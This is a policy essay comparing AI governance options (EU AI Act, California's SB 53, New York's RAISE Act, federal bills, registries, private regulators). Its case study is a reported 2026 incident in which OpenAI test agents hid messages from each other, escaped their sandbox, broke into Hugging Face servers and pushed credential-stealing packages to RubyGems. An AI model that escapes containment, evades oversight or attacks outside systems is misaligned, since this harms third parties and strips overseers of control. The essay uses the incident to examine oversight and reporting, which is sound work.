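*AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, discusses a model by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell that offers a more recent argument for speed. The idea is that if the world runs some risk every year until it develops better protection, faster progress means fewer dangerous years. With a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 39% over 50 years but only 22% over 25. This works for a continuing danger such as nuclear war, but not for a danger that lies in a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligence, because arriving sooner leaves less time to prepare. Unfriendly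 AI looks more like the second kind of danger.

£27 million can hardly speed up AI much when companies raise billions, although a single good idea might. A larger programme would need stronger safeguards. The Alignment Forum's *Regulation and AI risk* describes a 2012 proposal by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox for university boards that would review AI research as existing boards review medical experiments. A public funder could require approval from such a board before paying a grant, and could drop McGinnis's condition that every project must advance AI.

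Even a careful board would find some cases hard to judge. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems using people's judgments of which behaviour was better, partly to find a safer way to give machines goals. OpenAI later used the technique to turn its language models into ChatGPT, whose success intensified the commercial race. A board in 2017 would have had good reasons to fund that work and would have been unlikely to foresee the consequences.

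## How these proposals compare with legal regulation

A law applies to every company in the market, including those that take no public money and can therefore ignore the conditions on grants. By December 2026 the European Union and California had binding rules for frontier models in force, and New York's were due to start on 1 January 2027. The United States had no federal law of this kind. The existing laws mainly require developers to assess risks and report accidents, and none requires them to prove that a model is safe before training it.

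### From trigger to penalty

These laws apply above a certain amount of computing, because a developer knows that figure before it knows what the model can do.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Above 10²⁵ operations, plus any others the European Commission designates | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Which developers? | Any that put the model on the EU market | Mainly those with revenue above $500 million a year | Those with revenue above $500 million a year |
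| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts in January 2027 |

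Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and plans to sell it in Europe and America:

1. **Trigger.** The model is above the EU threshold, so the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It is below the American thresholds, so this model creates no duties in California or New York.
2. **Assessment.** The company tests the model, partly by attacking it, and reduces any risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. It also protects the model from theft.
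3. **Report.** If the model is involved in a serious incident, the company tells the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
4. **Supervision.** The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it.
5. **Penalty.** If the company disobeys, the Commission can fine it.

Most large developers try to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025. Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act.

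California's law relies more on publication. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks, and it can choose its own thresholds, as companies did under the Seoul commitments. Unlike those commitments, the law lets the state's attorney general fine a developer for breaking its framework. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's law is similar but has a shorter deadline and a new office to supervise developers.

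The American fines are small. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. If skipping a precaution saves that company $50 million, a single fine from California would not deter it even if the state always found out. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, so a 9% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. California can fine a company for several violations at once, and executives dislike the publicity, but the law's main value is the information it produces.

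### The federal bills of 2026

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, but not those on how people use AI. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the federal rules would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the Illinois legislature had passed its bill only weeks earlier. The draft would also have given CAISI, the government institute that tests models, a permanent legal basis, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

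TensorFeed, an AI news site, objected that the draft would replace California's fines with risk plans checked against voluntary standards. LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI wanted the bill to override fewer state laws and give federal officials somewhat more power. Representative Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of their plan as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

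Senators were considering stricter rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable precautions. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

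On the day President Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill for mandatory AI safety reviews. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if every senator consents, but a Republican objected, which was enough to stop it. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

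Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) wrote the morning after the election that they might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 in the House. They would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. He suspects a law requiring tests and approval for the most powerful models will pass in early 2027.

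Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. An override takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. By Hashim's figures, the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House, so Trump will probably have a large say in the bill's contents. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill, since AI companies are softening their opposition and the election went badly for his party.

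### The case for a law

The companies that join voluntary schemes tend to be those that object to them least. Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris declaration, and Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the September accord. Legal regulation gives a careful company less reason to cut corners, because its rivals must follow the same rules.

A legislature can also compel a company to disclose information. Under the accord, auditors report to the company's own directors, and METR can publish only what its agreement with a company allows. The European Commission can request documents directly from a company and fine it for supplying false ones.

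Finally, voters can remove legislators, but nobody elected the researchers who went to Asilomar in 2017 or the six executives who signed the accord. Hashim reports that voters passed more than 30 local measures restricting data centres in November. Those measures had little to do with whether a model might escape from a test, but they show that people want a say in how AI develops and will vote on it when they can.

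### The case against

Legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Legislators added the rules for these models late, which left a flaw in the duty to report incidents.

A law can be quicker to change if it lets officials fill in the details, as NIH did with its DNA guidelines. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recommends this for California, whose emergency office could then add new types of incident without waiting for the legislature. Another LawAI essay, on a strategy called radical optionality, advises governments to avoid overregulation for now while they build the institutions, information channels and legal powers they would need in a crisis. This advice is sensible if governments would have time to use those tools once a crisis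 began.

Legislators may also regulate the wrong thing. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders cannot tell from public data whether the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was that large. More efficient training will soon put very capable models below that threshold. LawAI would therefore require frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, regardless of size. McGinnis's objection that officials cannot define a friendly AI is weaker against this kind of duty, because officials do not need to define friendliness to ask whether a model broke into somebody's computer.

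National laws have limited reach abroad. The EU's rules apply to American companies that sell in Europe, but they may not cover a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory, and they do not cover a Chinese military project.

Regulatory capture is also a danger. Companies that know more than their regulator can influence its decisions, and large ones may welcome paperwork that small competitors cannot afford. The $500 million revenue threshold in the American laws eases this burden on smaller companies. Money in politics is harder to address, although Hashim notes that the AI industry's campaign group lost the only competitive race it entered in November, while groups favouring safety did well.

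Officials can abuse a loosely worded law without any help from industry. In March 2026 the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department relied on a 2018 law that Congress wrote with spying and sabotage in mind. According to LawAI's account, a federal appeals court upheld the decision, although the judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. In a separate case, a judge in California found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the first case. A government with the power to block unsafe models might also use it against a company it dislikes.

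American free-speech law limits what a statute can make companies disclose. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and other disputed content, because those parts probably forced companies to speak on controversial subjects. A developer might make the same complaint about having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. A requirement to report confidentially that a model got out of its test environment should be easier to defend, since the report states a fact and goes only to officials.

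### Registration and private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed ways for governments to regulate a technology they do not understand well, including a national registry. Developers would confidentially tell the government about each large model, and nobody could legally sell or use an unregistered one. Officials would learn what models exist before having to write detailed rules for them. The registry would have to include models that companies keep for themselves, because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was one of those.

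Hadfield, with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, has also argued for licensed private regulators. The government would set the required result, such as a maximum rate of escapes from test environments. Private firms would compete to work out how to achieve it, and each developer would have to hire one. The government would check the firms' results and withdraw the licence of any that did badly.

Having private firms regulate AI developers under government oversight could bring in expertise that a ministry cannot afford, and the firms could update their methods much faster than a legislature. But developers would choose and pay their own regulators, so a lenient firm might win the most customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities from issuers who were paying the agencies. Because disasters are rare, the government would have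 few results to judge firms by, so it would need enough experts of its own to spot a lenient firm before a serious accident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity test were supposed to work alone, and many of their tasks had no known solution. They found ways to leave each other messages and get online, then went looking for answers in other companies' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

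- **Late May.** An OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the response in July did not understand how significant this was.
- **4 to 8 July.** The agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI closed the security holes it knew about and resumed the tests.
- **10 to 12 July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.
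- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced the attack.
- **19 to 21 July.** A security alert led OpenAI to the agents. It connected them to the attack, told Hugging Face and announced its part publicly.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but neither action raised their test scores.

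### What could have prevented it

If a researchers' meeting had called for an outside team to run a break-out test, OpenAI would have been free to ignore the request. A statute could have made the test compulsory, but none did. California required OpenAI to send regular summaries of the risks from models it used internally, but let the company decide how thoroughly to assess those risks.

A grant programme would have required nothing of OpenAI, because the company does not depend on public grants. Publicly funded research might still have produced something useful that OpenAI could have chosen to adopt, such as a way to make agents give up on impossible tasks.

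The May sighting was the best opportunity for a security partnership, because OpenAI could have warned the other members of the Frontier Model Forum that agents were getting out of a common type of test environment. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both later said their own models had hacked real systems during tests, so the warning would have reached companies that needed it. But the Forum's agreement does not require members to report near misses, and a warning shared only among its six members would not have helped Hugging Face, which is not a member.

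An international agency that counted chips would have found nothing wrong, because OpenAI was running a permitted test at a known site. The stronger authority that OpenAI proposed in 2023 could have required an audit, but the audit would have needed to cover the test environment as well as the model.

### Who could have stopped it

OpenAI's alert came eleven days after the tests resumed. Legislatures, conferences and grant panels generally take longer than that to act, and an agency modeled on the IAEA would have needed part of that time to request access from the US government.

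A partnership that included Hugging Face had the best chance of helping. If Hugging Face had sent technical signs of the break-in to a shared hub by 16 July, an engineer at OpenAI might have recognised the company's own test a few days sooner. But by then the agents had been inside Hugging Face for several days.

A statute can help during an attack only through duties it set beforehand. It might require software that automatically halts a test as soon as an agent reaches the internet, and a named employee with authority to keep the test halted. Both would have mattered in July, when OpenAI restarted its tests without understanding what had gone wrong.

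### What each could have demanded afterwards

After the attack, a statute could have helped more than any of these proposals. OpenAI chose its own investigators, including the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research. It published a detailed report in August, and METR and Redwood published theirs separately. This was better than many companies would have done, but it was voluntary. SB 53 does not let California's emergency office order a technical investigation or even a follow-up report. LawAI wants the office to be able to demand records and testimony, and developers to keep the evidence for five years.

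A person who broke into 41 servers could go to prison under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Prosecutors would struggle to apply it to OpenAI, because they would have to show what the company intended, and no employee told the agents to attack anyone. LawAI thinks prosecutors should test the law in court and Congress should extend it to developers who recklessly let their agents break in.

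A security partnership could have shared the fixes quickly. OpenAI did some of this by itself when it notified the maker of the software its agents had exploited. A researchers' meeting could have revised its rules after the report, or asked laboratories to delay such tests until they had better containment. A funder could have paid independent teams to repeat the analysis.

An international agency would be most useful when the victim and the AI company are in different countries. In June, AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, breached an Australian government health portal. Australia cannot summon an American company's engineers, but an agency with direct access to companies, like Euratom's, could have investigated.

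### The gap in Europe's reporting rule

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. This looks like a success for the Act, but LawAI argues that the law may not have required the report. The question turns on what counts as a "serious incident", and the Act defines one by its results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
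- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition predates the rules on general-purpose models, and nobody adapted it to them. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the legal sense, no one was hurt, and no public evidence points to a serious breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the Act therefore did not require anyone to report a large autonomous cyberattack.

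The Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, does the same, but neither document binds a court. Their wording evidently covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, since one of the Commission's examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment. About 1,200 agents were involved and some 700 took part in the attack, which makes it hard to call the breach minor.

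The Act also may not have covered the models. It applies to models on the EU market, and the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, on 9 July, after the agents began misbehaving but before they entered Hugging Face. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident under the Act, including the prototype's part in it. If only unreleased models had carried out the attack, it might have gone unreported.

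This legal question also matters in practice. In May, OpenAI's agents had flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Australian incident.

California's definition has a similar gap. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and the catastrophic risk category covers only harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, which is very hard to judge. The governor has ordered officials to recommend a wider definition. LawAI suggests listing events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's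 controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not these cause harm.

### Deadlines and near misses

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, the day after it made the connection. None of the three laws would have required earlier disclosure, even if all of them had clearly covered the attack and their deadlines had run from 20 July. New York's deadline would have been 23 July. The Code of Practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so its deadline would have been 25 July, and California's would have been 4 August.

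A duty to report near misses might have led OpenAI to report what its team saw in late May, which would have given officials about six weeks to ask questions before the agents reached Hugging Face. But companies can report only what they recognise, and the people in charge missed the significance of the May sighting. LawAI would therefore also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The AI Office and its American counterparts would need enough staff to read the reports, because a warning about an odd message between agents is easy to overlook among hundreds of others.

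Fear of punishment is another obstacle, which American aviation has partly overcome. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though accidents and crimes are excluded. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. Because NASA is not the regulator, pilots can tell it things they might hide from an inspector. Separating the two roles in this way would resolve much of the conflict in Barrat's plan for a body that would both share ideas and inspect. LawAI suggests a similar safe harbour for AI companies, or at least a promise that the AI Office will treat companies as acting in good faith if they report everything.

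### The five side by side

| | Who is bound? | Speed | Information gained | Sanction | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' meeting | Nobody | Days to write rules, if the participants agree | What participants choose to say | None | Wide, since scientists from rival countries attend |
| Security partnership | Members, by agreement | Hours or days once it exists | Flaws and threats that members choose to report | At most, loss of membership | Mainly one country and its allies |
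| International agency | Member states, and companies if the treaty says so | Years to set up; days or weeks to inspect | Inspections and declared inventories | Referral to governments | Widest, if the US and China join |
| Grant programme | Researchers who take the money | Months to make a grant; years for results | Published research | Loss of funding | As far as the funder allows |
| Statute | Every developer the law covers, willing or not | Years to pass; days to report an incident | Whatever the law says companies must reveal | Fines, and in the EU withdrawal of the model | Foreign companies that sell in the market |

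The arrangement that is quickest to set up has almost no power to punish, and the ones that can punish take years. A government that starts drafting only after an accident will therefore have to rely on the companies' goodwill for the first few years, as Congress did in 2026.

A statute is the strongest of the five options inside one large market, but a poor statute can be worse than none if it overrides better ones, as LawAI worried the June draft would. A statute also depends on a regulator with the skill and will to enforce it. The EU could fine developers from August 2026, but the size of the maximum fine matters little until companies believe the Commission will impose it.

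### Where they combine

Engineers and legislators have divided this work before, with engineers setting technical standards and legislators making them binding. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state passed boiler rules two years later. Other states wrote different rules, so the American Society of Mechanical Engineers drew up a common code. It set requirements such as the thickness of the steel, and most states eventually made it law. In 1977 a Cambridge ordinance similarly extended the NIH guidelines on DNA research to companies that took no grants.

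AI law has begun to work this way. The EU's Code of Practice turns general duties into specific ones, and a developer can follow it to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 makes each company's own safety framework enforceable. Companies may therefore write weak frameworks that are easy to follow. Stelling and colleagues gave low marks to the frameworks they graded, and California cannot fine a company for following a weak one. A common standard from outside the companies would be harder to weaken.

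For tests like OpenAI's, the combination might look like this:

1. Researchers agree on how an outside team should try to break out of a test environment, and what counts as passing.
2. Public grants pay for better break-out tests, which no single company has much reason to develop for its rivals.
3. A statute requires the test before any developer runs agents that can hack, and lets a regulator adopt new versions of the standard.
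4. When agents find a new way out, the developer tells a security partnership, which warns the others before the standard catches up.
5. Regulators in different countries accept each other's results. An international agency checks that the regulators are doing their job, as Trager and colleagues proposed.

The first four steps do not need a treaty. The fifth could start small, since the AI Act already lets European regulators share some of what they learn with American ones. OpenAI has called for global standards for reporting incidents. LawAI thinks the EU's rules could be the starting point, but the Commission would first have to decide whether they cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.
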